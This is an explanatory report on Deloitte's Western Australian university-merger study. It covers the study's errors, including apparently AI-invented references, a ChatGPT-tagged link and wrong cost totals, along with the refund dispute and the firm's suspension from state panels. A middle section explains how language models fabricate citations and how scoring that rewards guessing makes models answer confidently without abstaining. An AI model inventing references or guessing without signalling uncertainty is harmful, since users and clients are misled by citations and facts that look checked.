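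Agencies apply the policy through an online self-assessment called the AI Assurance Framework. The April 2025 version covers "non-trivial" AI projects, whether the agency builds or buys the system (WA Government, 2025). An executive in the agency approves the assessment, and a central office enters it in a register. An advisory board reviews projects that have a medium or higher risk, cost more than A$5 million or draw on a particular digital fund, but agencies don't have to follow its advice.

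The framework probably did not apply to the merger report. Its examples are purchases of AI systems, such as software that detects objects in images, whereas the state was buying an economic study from a firm that used a chatbot.

The state's advice on chatbots, the WA Government's *Large Language Models* (2025), was more relevant. It covers suppliers with access to the state's information, which Deloitte very likely had. It advises users to check AI output against other sources and find reliable references, and not to use the tools to replace their own research or for questions where "local context and nuance is critical". A study of three Perth universities raises many such questions.

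The state did not object to AI-aided research as such. The WA Government's *Artificial Intelligence toolkit for WA public sector staff* includes a scenario in which an official asks ChatGPT to explain the basics of an unfamiliar field and then checks that understanding with an expert. Deloitte's declared uses were compatible with this advice if its staff did the checking.

Advice binds a consultant only if the contract says so, and what Deloitte's contract said about AI is not publicly known. The WA Government's *Artificial Intelligence Frequently Asked Questions* now refers agencies to model clauses for suppliers that may use AI, but the state may have added this after Deloitte finished. The WA Department of Treasury and Finance's *Procurement Templates and Documents* lists the May 2026 changes to the state's standard contracts, none of which concerned AI. Federal agencies have had more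 specific clauses. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 327* describes ready-made ones for cases where, for example, "a consultant uses AI in the preparation of presentations and reports".

### The link with ChatGPT's tag

The merger report cites a World Health Organization document using a web address that contains "utm_source=chatgpt.com". Website owners use tags like this to see where visitors came from, and the tags do not normally change which page opens. According to OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers*, ChatGPT adds the tag automatically so that publishers can count the visitors it sends them.

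The tag gets into a report when someone clicks or copies a link in ChatGPT and pastes the address into a reference without trimming it. In June 2025, a few weeks before Buti announced the merger study, OpenAI began adding the tag to the further links ChatGPT lists under "More", as well as to the sources it cites in an answer, as Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Updates To Improve Tracking In Analytics With More UTM Parameters* (2025) reported. A consultant using ChatGPT for research that autumn would have seen the tag often.

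So somebody got this address from ChatGPT, probably someone at Deloitte. There is a small chance that a consultant copied it from another document, since tagged links are now common enough for that to happen. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) reports nearly 17,000 Google Scholar results for links with the tag.

The tag does not show that ChatGPT wrote the sentence citing the document, that nobody at Deloitte read the document, or that the reference is wrong. Bienz and colleagues found a tagged link to a real work in a conference paper. The tag was still awkward, because the only AI use disclosed in that paper was correcting grammar.

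Deloitte said that AI had helped with research, which includes finding a World Health Organization document, so the tag fits its statement. The tag contradicts the statement only if a web address counts as an "AI output", which is a very strict reading. The references with mistakes are much stronger evidence against Deloitte, because they conflict with its assurance that staff checked everything.

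The absence of the tag from other links tells us little. Anyone can delete it, and Deloitte's in-house software may never have added one.

### How a language model gets a reference wrong

A language model generates text one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each according to how likely it is to follow the text so far. It learns these likelihoods from an enormous amount of writing but keeps no record of which document contributed what, so it generally cannot trace its own sentences back to their sources, as *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) explains. When a model gives a reference from memory, without looking it up, it writes a new one that resembles those in its training data.

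This works well for famous papers, because their titles, authors and journals appear together many times in the training data. For an obscure paper, the model has learned the usual form of a reference and the field's common surnames and journals, but not the details. Suppose a consultant asks for evidence that university mergers raise research output. The model might start with the surname of someone who writes about higher education, then add a plausible year and a title that person could have written. Each part is likely to follow the one before, but the cited paper may not exist.

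*Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) lists recognisable patterns in hallucinated citations: real journals paired with titles they never published, real surnames recombined into author lists that match no paper, and correctly formatted but invalid DOIs. Some titles also differ so much from a real paper's wording that no database can match them.

DOIs are especially hard to guess because a paper's title and authors don't determine the digits. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) summarises earlier studies in which models got titles right most often and DOIs least often, and frequently got volume and page numbers wrong.

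Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give a more general explanation in OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They argue that some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has had only its initial training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. DOIs and volume numbers are arbitrary in much the same way. The problem should also be worse for subjects that few people write about, and *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) confirms this for references. The structure of Western Australia's university sector is probably one of those subjects.

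A model could still answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that most of the usual tests discourage this because they award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, while abstaining scores none, so the best strategy is always to guess. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a guess with a 30% chance of being right would score 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points on average.

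### How often it happens

Leading models differ widely in how readily they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. The firm takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and calculates the share on which the model guessed instead of declining to answer.

This rate is the share of failed questions on which a model guessed, not the share of all its answers that were wrong. A model that fails on 10 questions out of 100 and guesses on six of those has a rate of 60%, although it gave only six wrong answers. The test also does not measure references, and Deloitte most likely used models from 2025.

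Studies of how often AI models invent references are more relevant to this case. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten models and found that the share of hallucinated references ranged from 11% for GPT-5-mini to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and found a range of 14% to 95%. Because the rates vary so much, nobody can estimate how many false references to expect in the merger report without knowing which tools Deloitte's staff used and how they used them.

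*GhostCite* found that web search had no consistent effect on the problem. Rao and Callison-Burch tested three models with search switched on, including GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. They gave each model the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for the complete reference. The models got 83.6% of the details right, but only 50.9% of the references were entirely correct. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for famous ones, which suggests that the models relied on memory even when they could search.

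This task was easier than finding evidence for a claim, because the user had already identified the paper. The task resembles the citation formatting that went wrong in the federal report.

### Judging each kind of error

The two works that readers reportedly could not find are the best evidence of hallucination. Before generative AI, people made many mistakes in references but very rarely cited papers that did not exist. Bienz and colleagues checked the references in papers from four computing conferences in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and in 2025. Apart from trivial slips, every title cited in the 2021 papers existed at the source given in the reference. In the 2025 papers, 38 cited titles did not, and these were spread across all four conferences.

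The two works may still be found. If they do not exist, the simplest explanation is that AI hallucinated them, since Deloitte used AI for research. But false references also get into databases such as Google Scholar, so a consultant could have copied them without using AI.

The wrong DOI and the wrong journal volume are weaker evidence of AI use. Bienz and colleagues found incorrect DOIs in the 2021 papers as well as the 2025 ones, so people clearly make this mistake without AI. An analyst can also paste the wrong DOI or misread a volume number. These errors point towards AI here because the same report contains a ChatGPT link and cites two works that can't be traced.

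Most of the reference list seems to be real. Bienz and colleagues tried to make ChatGPT 5 invent a complete reference and failed, although it regularly added words to titles, named the wrong authors and gave invalid DOIs. If Deloitte's staff used a model of that generation, they would have got mostly real papers with errors in the details, which is roughly what readers found. The DOIs fit this explanation less well, since all twenty reportedly work.

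Researchers differ on how to distinguish a damaged reference from a hallucinated one. *CiteAudit* (2026) counts a reference as hallucinated if no database contains its title, even when the other details are plausible. *CiteCheck* (2026) has a separate category for references with minor corruption, which would include a wrong volume number. Some of the disagreement over whether Deloitte's references were "fake" may be about what the word means.

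The use of Curtin's old name looks more like a human mistake. The current name is very common in recent text, so a model trained on that text would probably use it at least some of the time. The report uses the old name 55 times, which suggests that someone chose it once and applied it throughout, perhaps after copying it from an old list of institutions. An AI given that list could have done the same. But if a chatbot had written the name in 55 places, it would have drafted a good part of the report, contrary to Deloitte's statement, and there is no other sign of AI drafting on that scale.

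The wrong totals most likely came from a spreadsheet or from the layout of the table. Both totals fit the costs of another scenario, which would be unlikely if a language model had got the arithmetic wrong. If the low and high totals were swapped, someone probably linked or pasted the wrong column. A chatbot could also have swapped them while reformatting the table, but Deloitte did not list reformatting tables among its uses of AI, and there is no evidence that this happened.

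Deloitte could settle most of these questions from its own files.

| Error | Most likely cause | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Works that readers cannot find | AI | Replies from the supposed authors, and Deloitte's chat records |
| DOI that leads to a different paper | AI or a copying mistake | Staff research notes and chat records |
| Wrong journal volume | AI or a copying mistake | Staff research notes and chat records |
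| Curtin's old name | A person working from an old document | Earlier drafts of the report |
| Wrong cost totals | Spreadsheet or table layout | The original spreadsheet, compared with the printed table |

### Checks that would have caught the errors

The quickest way to check a reference is to enter its DOI on the DOI system's website and see whether a page opens. This would have revealed no errors in the merger report, because all twenty DOIs reportedly lead to real papers. The checker also has to compare the title, authors and volume on that page with those in the report. Deloitte's staff may have clicked on the links, seen that they worked and believed they had checked the references.

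For sources without a DOI, the checker has to search for the title, though software can do much of this. Bienz and colleagues' program, which contains no AI, extracts the references from a paper and looks for exact matches in several databases. This typically leaves five to ten references for a person to examine. If a web search for one of those also fails, the person checks what is printed on the cited pages of the cited volume.

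Taking the details from the publisher's record instead of a chatbot is safer still. When Rao and Callison-Burch had the models revise their references against such records, the share that were entirely correct rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. More than a fifth still contained a mistake, so someone would have had to check them anyway.

Someone still has to read a source to check whether it supports the claim, and a reviewer short of time could start with the claims that matter most to the benefits. A search for "utm_source" would also have revealed within seconds at least one source that a chatbot had supplied.

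A reviewer could have checked the totals for all nine cases by simple addition in a few minutes. Analysts often add a spreadsheet column that subtracts the sum of the parts from the total. It should show zero in every row, or perhaps 1 because of rounding. In the two rows that Guardian Australia challenged, it would have shown differences in the hundreds. But if someone introduced the errors while moving figures into the report, only a check of the printed table would have caught them.

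Comparing the summary with the tables, another standard check, would probably have exposed the three-way total, which was far above the headline cost.

Little is known about what checks Deloitte or the state made. Deloitte's statement reportedly covers everything in the report, but the firm has not publicly explained who checked it or how, and it did not answer Guardian Australia's questions, according to Stanciuc. The state has not publicly described any checks it made before publishing the report. It advises agencies that they remain responsible for the accuracy of what they publish, even if they label it as AI-assisted.

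After the errors came out, the government said it "had been told" that they did not affect the modelling or findings. It did not name the source, which was most likely Deloitte, and the wording does not suggest that officials had tested the model themselves. Stephen Bartos, a professor at the University of Canberra, thought the study might need a full manual review or even a replacement, UA.News reported. The government instead told Deloitte to correct and reissue the report, which left the checking to the firm that had missed the errors.

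## Whether the errors change the report's findings

Deloitte's main finding was that the benefits of merging the universities would far exceed the costs. The firm and the state government maintain that the errors do not change this finding. Bartos thinks the errors are too extensive for anyone to rely on the study as it stands.

### Two views of the same errors

Deloitte called the errors minor and reportedly said its analysis is based on public data about the universities. If so, the model uses figures such as student numbers, income and staff costs, which a wrong journal volume in the reference list would not change.

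The government's position is somewhat more credible because it came after Guardian Australia had challenged the totals. Head Topics reported that in late November, when officials suspended Deloitte, they still maintained that the errors had not altered the modelling or findings. Although officials had an interest in defending the merger plan, by then they had little reason to protect the firm.

The defence based on public data is incomplete, because such data can show how many students the three universities have now but not how many more a merged university would attract. Analysts have to assume that number, and they usually base it on research on earlier mergers. A false or misattributed reference could therefore affect the results if Deloitte took a growth rate or a saving from it, but nobody has publicly shown that this happened.

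Bartos's argument is mostly about errors that nobody has found yet. Anyone can add two numbers or look up a reference, but only someone with Deloitte's spreadsheet can check its formulas. If the firm missed mistakes in the parts that are easiest to check, readers have less reason to trust the rest. Deloitte could answer that different people probably compiled the references and built the model, but that wouldn't explain the errors in the totals, which are part of the economic analysis. Bartos doesn't need to show that the findings are wrong, because a new report or a full manual check would be worthwhile even if it confirmed them.

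### When a wrong total matters

Suppose the town with two libraries publishes its analysis with the cost of the move mistyped as A$1.5 million instead of A$1 million. The printed table looks the same whether or not the spreadsheet contains the same error. If the spreadsheet has the correct cost, the benefit-cost ratio is still 1.23 and only the printed table is wrong. If the ratio is calculated from the wrong cost, it drops to 0.82 and the town cancels a worthwhile project.

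Two totals in the merger report are wrong. If Deloitte calculated its ratios from these printed totals, correcting them would have the following effects, assuming the benefits stay the same.

| Case | Printed total (A$ million) | Sum of the parts (A$ million) | Effect of the correction on the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curtin and UWA, high cost | 399 | 659 | Falls by about 39% |
| Three-way, low cost | 823 | 512 | Rises by about 61% |

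A ratio of 10 would become about 6.1 in the first case and 16.1 in the second. If the calculation did not use the printed totals, neither ratio would change.

These percentages are approximate because a benefit-cost ratio uses discounted costs, and the printed amounts may be undiscounted. They should still be roughly right if the money in both totals is spent on a similar timetable, because discounting would then shrink the wrong total and the correct total by a similar proportion.

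Discounting is also a reason to think that the ratios were not calculated from the printed totals. A cost can be discounted only if the year in which it falls is known. A single total covering both the years before day 1 and the five years after it doesn't show when each cost falls, so a properly built model would use yearly costs and produce the total only for display. A rapid analysis may have used the total as a shortcut, but that would be unusual.

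### What the published figures suggest

For the three-way merger, Deloitte's benefit-cost ratios reportedly range from 5.3 to 15.5, so the "16 times over" in Times Higher Education's headline is probably 15.5 rounded up. At that ratio, the headline cost of A$522 million implies benefits of A$8.09 billion, or A$7.57 billion after subtracting the cost, which is very close to the A$7.6 billion that Michael West Media gave for the merger.

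If Deloitte had divided by the wrong total of A$823 million, a ratio of 15.5 would imply a net benefit of about A$11.9 billion. So Deloitte probably did not use the wrong total to calculate the headline ratio. The match could be a coincidence, though, or the A$7.6 billion could belong to another scenario. It's also unclear why the headline cost is A$10 million more than the sum of the parts in the low-cost scenario. The check covers only the three-way merger, so the ratio for Curtin and UWA could still be about 65% too high, in which case it would need to be cut by 39%.

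Even then, errors of this size could not turn a good project into a bad one. Cutting the lowest three-way ratio by 39% would still leave it at 3.2. A much higher cost would not be enough either. South Australia's merger could cost A$1.11 billion in state money and university reserves, according to Hayne's figures, as reported by Jagran Josh. If the three-way merger cost that much, its highest ratio would fall from 15.5 to about 7.3.

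Deloitte's model file would show whether the errors change the report's findings. An outsider could see which cells the ratio formulas use, correct the totals and check whether the ratios change. The reissued report would be weaker evidence, because if Deloitte changes the totals but not the ratios, readers couldn't tell whether the ratios never depended on the totals or nobody recalculated them. To rule out the second possibility, Deloitte would have to publish the yearly costs and benefits along with the discount rate.

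The original report alone is enough for a partial test. If Deloitte assumed the same benefits in every cost scenario, each merger should have its highest benefit-cost ratio in the low-cost scenario. A merger with its highest ratio in the high-cost scenario would suggest that the model used swapped totals.

### Which merger has the best ratio?

In its key findings, Deloitte reportedly says the three-way merger has the largest benefit-cost ratio. But its table of results reportedly shows a higher range of ratios for merging only Murdoch and UWA (9.9 to 27.0) than for the three-way merger (5.3 to 15.5).

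The sentence is more likely to be wrong than the table, because the table's figure of 15.5 for the three-way merger matches the ratio reported in the press. Perhaps whoever wrote the sentence confused the ratio with the net benefit, which is benefits minus costs. A large project can have a bigger net benefit but a smaller ratio than a small one. For example, spending A$1 to gain A$10 gives a ratio of 10 and a net benefit of A$9, while spending A$100 to gain A$500 gives a ratio of 5 and a net benefit of A$400.

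If merging Murdoch and UWA cost A$250 million, a figure invented for this example, the two mergers would compare as follows at the top ratios.

| | Three-way merger | Murdoch and UWA |
|---|---|---|
| Cost (A$ million) | 522 | 250 |
| Benefit-cost ratio | 15.5 | 27.0 |
| Benefits (A$ million) | 8,091 | 6,750 |
| Net benefit (A$ million) | 7,569 | 6,500 |

When a government can choose only one of several options and can fund any of them, economists usually advise it to pick the one with the largest net benefit, which here is the three-way merger. Including Curtin adds A$272 million in costs and A$1,341 million in benefits, a ratio of 4.9 for the extra spending. That is still good, though far below 15.5. At the bottom of the two ranges, with the same costs, including Curtin would add only about A$1.07 in benefits for each extra dollar of cost. The ratio matters more when money is short and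 the state could spend the difference on other projects.

The three-way merger doesn't necessarily have the highest net benefit. At the top ratios, it does only if merging Murdoch and UWA costs less than about 56% as much as merging all three, and at the bottom ratios the limit is about 48%. If the low and high totals in the appendix were swapped, merging Curtin and UWA costs around 80% as much as the three-way merger, so leaving out Murdoch saves only a fifth. For the three-way merger to have the highest net benefit, leaving out Curtin would have to save about half. That is possible, since Curtin is the largest of the three, but it isn't obvious.

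Anyone can check this against the costs for Murdoch and UWA in the appendix. If those costs are above the limit, the smaller merger is better on both measures, and Deloitte's figures support a different plan from the one the government chose. If they are below it, either the table or the statement about the largest ratio is still wrong. Either way, the government's assurance that the findings stand is too broad.

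### What the benefits depend on

Since the benefits are so much larger than the costs, the main finding depends mostly on whether the benefits are realistic. Deeks ridiculed some of them when the report came out, according to Times Higher Education. He later warned that the case collapses if the assumed improvements don't occur or are much smaller. At Deloitte's lowest benefit-cost ratio for a three-way merger, 5.3, about 81% of the benefits would have to disappear before the merger only broke even. At the highest ratio, the figure is 94%. The case could therefore survive losing half the benefits, but not nearly all of them.

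The likelihood of such a failure depends on how many separate benefits there are. If half of the total came from extra students and the federal limits on enrolment prevented all of that growth, the lowest ratio would fall to about 2.7. If almost all of the benefits depended on extra students, directly or through the research their fees pay for, the same limits could invalidate the whole case. Critics' complaint about "nice round numbers" matters for the same reason. When billions of dollars of benefits rest on one guess, readers need to see how a lower guess would change the result.

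Deloitte also had to assume what would happen without a merger. Economists call this the base case, and only improvements on it count as benefits. Deeks, who argues for gradual improvement, says nobody has examined the claim that "incremental change will not deliver", Times Higher Education reported. If the Perth universities could achieve half of the projected gains without merging, only the other half would be a benefit of the merger.

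Hayne makes a similar argument about student numbers. She says Perth has the second-lowest number of universities per person of Australia's eight capital cities and will probably need more as its population grows. If so, some growth in enrolments would happen without a merger.

Barnaba, who leads the steering committee for the business case, is more pessimistic about the base case. He told a business forum that there was "unequivocal" evidence that the local university system was underperforming, in contrast to the state's economy. Chakma, the UWA vice-chancellor, warned that the state's universities, including his own, would lose ground in Australian research unless they dealt with their lack of scale. If they are right, the gap between merging and not merging is larger. But poor performance now doesn't show that merging is the best remedy, and a fair comparison would include reforms short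 of a merger.

The value of the extra interstate students and research funding the government hopes for depends on whether benefits are counted for the state or for the whole country. A student who moves from Melbourne to Perth is a gain for Western Australia but largely a loss for Victoria, and the same applies to a federal grant that would otherwise have gone to another state. A state may reasonably count such gains in its own analysis, but most of them cancel out nationally, so a premier asking for federal help would need an analysis of the benefits to the whole country.

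### Evidence from past mergers

Merging universities can save money on administration if one finance or personnel office replaces three. Woelert and Croucher (2026) argue in *Doing More With Less?* that such savings are unlikely in Perth because Australian universities are already too large to benefit. The average Australian university has more than 35,000 students, about two and a half times as many as the average Canadian one.

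Woelert and Croucher rely partly on a 2022 study by Tran and Dollery, who found that the share of spending that went on administration fell as Australian universities grew to about 15,000 students and rose beyond that size. In a 2014 study of British universities, Andrews and Boyne found the same pattern when they compared spending on central administration with spending in faculties and departments. Woelert and Croucher's own continuing research suggests that the number of senior managers grows in proportion to student numbers.

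The merged Perth university, with almost 120,000 students, would be about eight times the size at which administration was cheapest in Tran and Dollery's study. Few Australian universities are anywhere near that large, so the studies provide little evidence of the exact effect at that size. They also compare universities of different sizes and don't follow the same ones through a merger. Large universities may spend more on administration because they do more research or run more campuses.

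However, an older local study, Turner and Brown's *Time for a Western Australian 'Group of Three'?* (2015), found theoretical savings from merging three of the state's universities. Turner and Brown described their essay as speculative, and it estimated what a merger could save, while the studies of administrative spending measured what large universities actually spend. Measured spending is better evidence, but neither kind settles the case for the merger. The government's public argument relies more on students and research money than on cheaper administration.

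Forecasts of merger benefits have been too optimistic in Britain's National Health Service, according to *What do we want?*, published by HEPI, a British higher education think tank. Hospital organisations that merged between 1997 and 2006 consistently overestimated reductions in capacity and planned treatment, a rough measure of cost savings. Those that merged between 2012 and 2022 overestimated the benefits and underestimated the drawbacks. HEPI calls this "appraisal optimism bias" and warns that university mergers could suffer from it too. It also argues that merger assessments should include effects on students' lives, such as longer journeys or a disrupted move to a new degree programme.

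Hospitals differ from universities, and optimism alone wouldn't necessarily bring a ratio of 5.3 below 1, because the benefits would have to be more than five times too high. But the record is a good reason to treat the top of Deloitte's range as unlikely.

Chakma, by contrast, says most past university mergers, despite early "growing pains", produced institutions that were "more than the sum of their parts". His examples are mostly successful universities, but many successful universities have never merged, so the examples can't show how much merging contributed. A better test would compare merged universities with similar ones that stayed separate, over a period long enough to include the growing pains.

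### Deloitte's interest in mergers

Deloitte had previously been a paid consultant to the two universities that merged to form Adelaide University. Geoffrey Watson, a barrister and a director of the Centre for Public Integrity, called that appointment "flawed" in InDaily's *Should Deloitte be involved in the SA university merger?* (2023). He thought public agencies should manage something so important to the state's education system. The reply was that Deloitte had won a rigorous competitive tender, overseen by independent probity and procurement advisers.

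That reply is about how the universities chose Deloitte, not whether a firm that earns money from carrying out mergers should advise a government on whether to have one. If a Perth merger went ahead, Deloitte could expect to compete for work on it, and the possible fees were much larger than the fee for the analysis. If consultants received 1% of the A$522 million cost, they would share A$5.2 million, about 31 times what the state paid for the merger report.

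This gives Deloitte a reason to favour mergers, but there is no evidence that it influenced the figures, and the error in the three-way total made the government's preferred merger look more expensive. The Adelaide work may also have made Deloitte better at the analysis, since few firms know what it costs to combine Australian universities. A state can get this experience without the conflict of interest by hiring such a firm for the analysis on the condition that it does not bid for later work on the merger.

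## The refund claim and the three-month suspension

Western Australia asked Deloitte for part of its fee in mid-October 2026 and for all of it by late November. In between, Guardian Australia found the errors in the cost totals, and talks between the state and the firm ended without a payment.

### From part of the fee to all of it

Buti reportedly described the errors as typos at first. That could describe a wrong journal volume, but not works that nobody can find. He was soon reportedly angry with the firm, and he told reporters that he would ask for part of the money back. Such errors should not have occurred, he said, according to UA.News. Zempilas, the opposition leader, reportedly called for a full refund.

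By 22 October the government had told Deloitte to correct and reissue the report. A few days later a government spokesperson told Guardian Australia that the state had written to the firm to speed up the refund, Stanciuc reported. It isn't clear how much the letter asked for. "Speed up" suggests that officials already expected a refund, so Deloitte may have agreed by then to repay something.

If so, the agreement did not last. The suspension was public by 25 November, when Cedar News' *Debacle Reported by Deloitte suspended by WA government after AI* (2026) reported it in one line. The state was now demanding the whole A$166,000, and Deloitte had not paid. Buti said he was embarrassed and that talks with the firm had not produced a satisfactory result. According to Head Topics, he threatened unspecified further measures if the money did not arrive.

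The government has not publicly explained why it raised its claim. The wrong totals are probably one reason, since the economic analysis was what the state was paying for. The failed talks may be another, because a client that thinks an offer is too low often responds by asking for the full amount. Zempilas had also made it politically awkward to settle for less.

### What the contract may allow

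The contract for the merger report is not public, so any account of the state's legal position is partly inference.

The state's standard terms for buying services are called the General Conditions of Contract. The August 2023 edition applies to firms on the state's panel for audit and financial advice, according to the panel's tender document, the WA Department of Finance's *Request & Addenda* (2024). The state later suspended Deloitte from this panel and one other. If an agency hired Deloitte through this panel for the merger report, these conditions most likely govern the dispute.

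Under the panel's terms, a firm that misses its performance indicators commits an "Event of Default". In most contracts, this is a breach that lets the other side use stronger remedies, such as suspension or termination. But the indicators concern a firm's place on the panel, so a default would not automatically entitle an agency to a refund for one job. To get a refund, the state needs a term in that job's contract or a claim under general law.

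Many service contracts let a client reject defective work, have the supplier redo it for free, and recover the payment if the second attempt also fails. If Deloitte's contract has a clause like this, the order to correct and reissue the report was the first step, and the state may not be entitled to a refund unless Deloitte fails to carry out that order. This could be why Deloitte has not paid, although the firm has not publicly given a reason.

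The state is also asking for both a refund and a corrected report, remedies that clients normally have to choose between. If Deloitte returned the whole fee and delivered the corrected report, the government would get its cost-benefit analysis for free.

### Why a full refund is hard to claim

Without a refund clause, the state would have to rely on general Australian contract law. A client can recover everything it paid if it received nothing of what it paid for, which lawyers call a total failure of consideration. Courts apply this test strictly. In Baltic Shipping v Dillon (1993), a passenger wanted her whole fare back after her cruise ship sank on the tenth day of a 14-day voyage. The High Court refused because she had enjoyed most of the cruise, though it allowed her compensation for distress.

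The state is in a similar position. It received a complete report, published it and used it to argue for the merger. The government also maintains that the errors do not affect the findings, and it plans to examine the report's data alongside new information in the business case. Deloitte's lawyers could cite this as evidence that the report had value.

The state could instead claim damages, which compensate a client for losses caused by the defects. If Deloitte corrects the report for free, the state's loss is small, perhaps some staff time. If the state has to pay someone else to check or redo the analysis, that could cost as much as the original fee or more. So the best legal argument for a full refund is Bartos's view that the study may need replacing. The government has not accepted that view, and doing so would strengthen its claim against Deloitte but also weaken the published case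 for the merger.

The government also could not easily charge Deloitte for the business case, a more detailed study that it was always going to pay for.

Deloitte's assurance that staff had checked everything may give the state another basis for its claim. The Australian Consumer Law prohibits misleading conduct in business, including misleading statements to a client. The state would have to show that the assurance was misleading and that relying on it caused a loss. The same law guarantees that suppliers will take due care, but for business services this guarantee generally covers only purchases of up to A$100,000, so it probably doesn't apply here.

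The state's acceptance of the report probably would not defeat its entire claim. A client that pays for work doesn't normally give up its rights over defects it could not reasonably have noticed. This helps the state with the references, since few clients look up every source in a consultant's report, but less with the totals, which anyone could have added up.

A partial refund has a firmer basis, but its size is open to argument. In 2025 the federal government recovered the final instalment of its fee, about 22% of the total. The same share of A$166,000 would be about A$37,000, but nobody has said publicly whether Western Australia also paid in instalments.

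Neither side has much reason to go to court over A$166,000, because legal costs could use up a large part of it. Deloitte may care more about the precedent. If it returned a whole fee for a report whose findings it defends, other clients with faulty reports could ask for the same. The state's control over future work therefore probably gives it more leverage in these talks than its legal claim does.

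### How the supplier panels work

A common use arrangement is a standing panel of suppliers that the state chooses through one tender, so that agencies can buy from them without running a full tender each time. Some panels are mandatory. According to the WA Government's *Approved register of CUA buyers* (2026), a state agency must buy from the firms on a mandatory panel unless it had an earlier contract or the Department of Treasury and Finance has approved an exemption.

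Each purchase involves two contracts. The first is a head agreement, in which the state and the firm settle general matters such as maximum hourly rates. An agency that needs work done then sends out a quote form, a firm makes an offer, and the agency's acceptance creates a second contract for that job. A suspended firm presumably keeps its head agreement but cannot win new jobs under it.

The suspension covers two panels. The first, for audit and financial advice, has nine categories:

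- audits
- forensic audits, which look for fraud and similar misconduct
- probity services, which check that a process such as a tender is fair
- risk advice
- financial, accounting and tax advice
- commercial advice
- assessments of companies' finances
- reviews of programs, projects and business processes
- actuarial services

The second panel covers information and communications technology services. Large accounting firms sell a lot of both kinds of work, so the two panels are a sensible choice if the aim is to pressure Deloitte.

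### What Deloitte can still do

The suspension is narrower than the word "banned" in Head Topics' headline suggests. Eight of the nine categories in the audit and financial advice panel are mandatory, but only for public authorities in the Perth metropolitan area. The ninth, program and project reviews, is optional everywhere.

Agencies could buy services in an optional category from the previous version of this panel or go outside it under the ordinary procurement rules, according to the WA Government's *Audit and Financial Advisory Services CUAAFA2018*. If the same rule applies now, an agency could still hire Deloitte to review a program, and an agency outside Perth could perhaps hire it for other advice too. Few officials are likely to do so while a minister is publicly demanding money from the firm.

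Deloitte can presumably also compete for state contracts that neither panel covers. The suspension does not affect its work for private clients, the federal government or other states.

It is less clear whether the suspension covers existing contracts. Head Topics reports that it stops Deloitte from "bidding on or executing" most state projects, which would include work already under way. That wording is probably imprecise, because stopping an audit or a software project halfway would hurt the agency at least as much as the firm, and the state let existing contracts continue when it made a similar arrangement with KPMG in June.

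If existing work continues, Deloitte can still correct the merger report. It probably can't bid through the panels to provide financial or commercial advice on the merger's business case until the suspension ends, and much of the preparation will happen in those months. This reduces the firm's conflict of interest over the merger, but only for three months.

### Suspension under the debarment rules

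Western Australia also has a formal system for excluding suppliers, which began in January 2022 under the Procurement Act 2020 and a set of regulations. The state's guide for agencies, *Debarment Regime*, explains the possible measures. The decision-maker can use any of them only if excluding the supplier is in the public interest.

| Measure | Ground | Longest period |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | An investigation into Category A conduct, the most serious offences on the state's list | 12 months at first, then six months at a time, up to five years |
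| Debarment, Category A | A conviction or penalty for such an offence, or conduct that the supplier has not denied | Five years |
| Debarment, Category B | Offences on a second list | Two years |
| Debarment for other conduct | Conduct that makes buying from the supplier likely to harm public confidence in procurement, the state's reputation or agencies' business risk | Two years |

The state almost certainly did not use these rules against Deloitte. They allow a suspension only during an investigation into Category A conduct, and nobody has publicly accused Deloitte of such an offence over the merger report. The first suspension period under the rules is 12 months, while Deloitte's suspension is for three. A suspension under the rules would also bar Deloitte from any new contract with agencies covered by the Procurement Act, but the actual suspension applies to two panels. The state keeps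 no public register of suspended suppliers, yet it announced Deloitte's suspension.

The panel contracts are the most likely source of the state's power to suspend Deloitte. The state has not publicly named a clause, but it may have treated the faulty report as a default under one of the contracts or relied on a general right to suspend a firm. A default over the report would explain a suspension from the audit and financial advice panel more easily than one from the technology panel, because the merger report was not a technology project.

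The type of suspension matters to Deloitte because, under the debarment rules, an agency cannot extend a suspended supplier's contracts or increase their scope, and must reject any bid that names the supplier as a subcontractor. A suspension under a panel contract may have neither effect. It is also unclear which companies the state has suspended. Head Topics names Deloitte Touche Tohmatsu, the Australian partnership, but does not mention related companies.

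### Could the state debar Deloitte?

Debarment is one further measure Buti could have had in mind, and only the ground in the last row of the table seems to fit. The state could argue that another faulty report, a year after the federal refund, damages public confidence in how the state buys advice. Buti's own embarrassment would be some evidence of harm to the state's reputation.

The case against debarment looks stronger. Deloitte disclosed that it had used AI, nobody has shown that it intended to mislead, and the government itself maintains that the report's findings stand. A two-year exclusion from all state work would be a severe penalty for errors in one A$166,000 report. The state's guide does not list refusing to pay a disputed refund as a ground for debarment, though the state could argue that the refusal adds to agencies' business risk.

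The director general of the finance department, not Buti, would decide whether to exclude Deloitte. An agency that suspects a supplier refers the matter to the state's procurement officials, and the director general investigates. The supplier can make submissions. Instead of excluding the firm, the director general can invite it to sign an undertaking, which for Deloitte might mean promising to have someone outside the project team check every reference and total. Failing to cooperate with the investigation is itself a ground for debarment.

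If the director general debars a firm, the state publishes its name, notifies the heads of all agencies and removes the firm's registration from the state's tender website. Agencies may then end or keep their existing contracts with the firm, but they cannot extend or enlarge them. An agency that badly needs the firm can ask for a waiver, which the director general grants only in exceptional circumstances.

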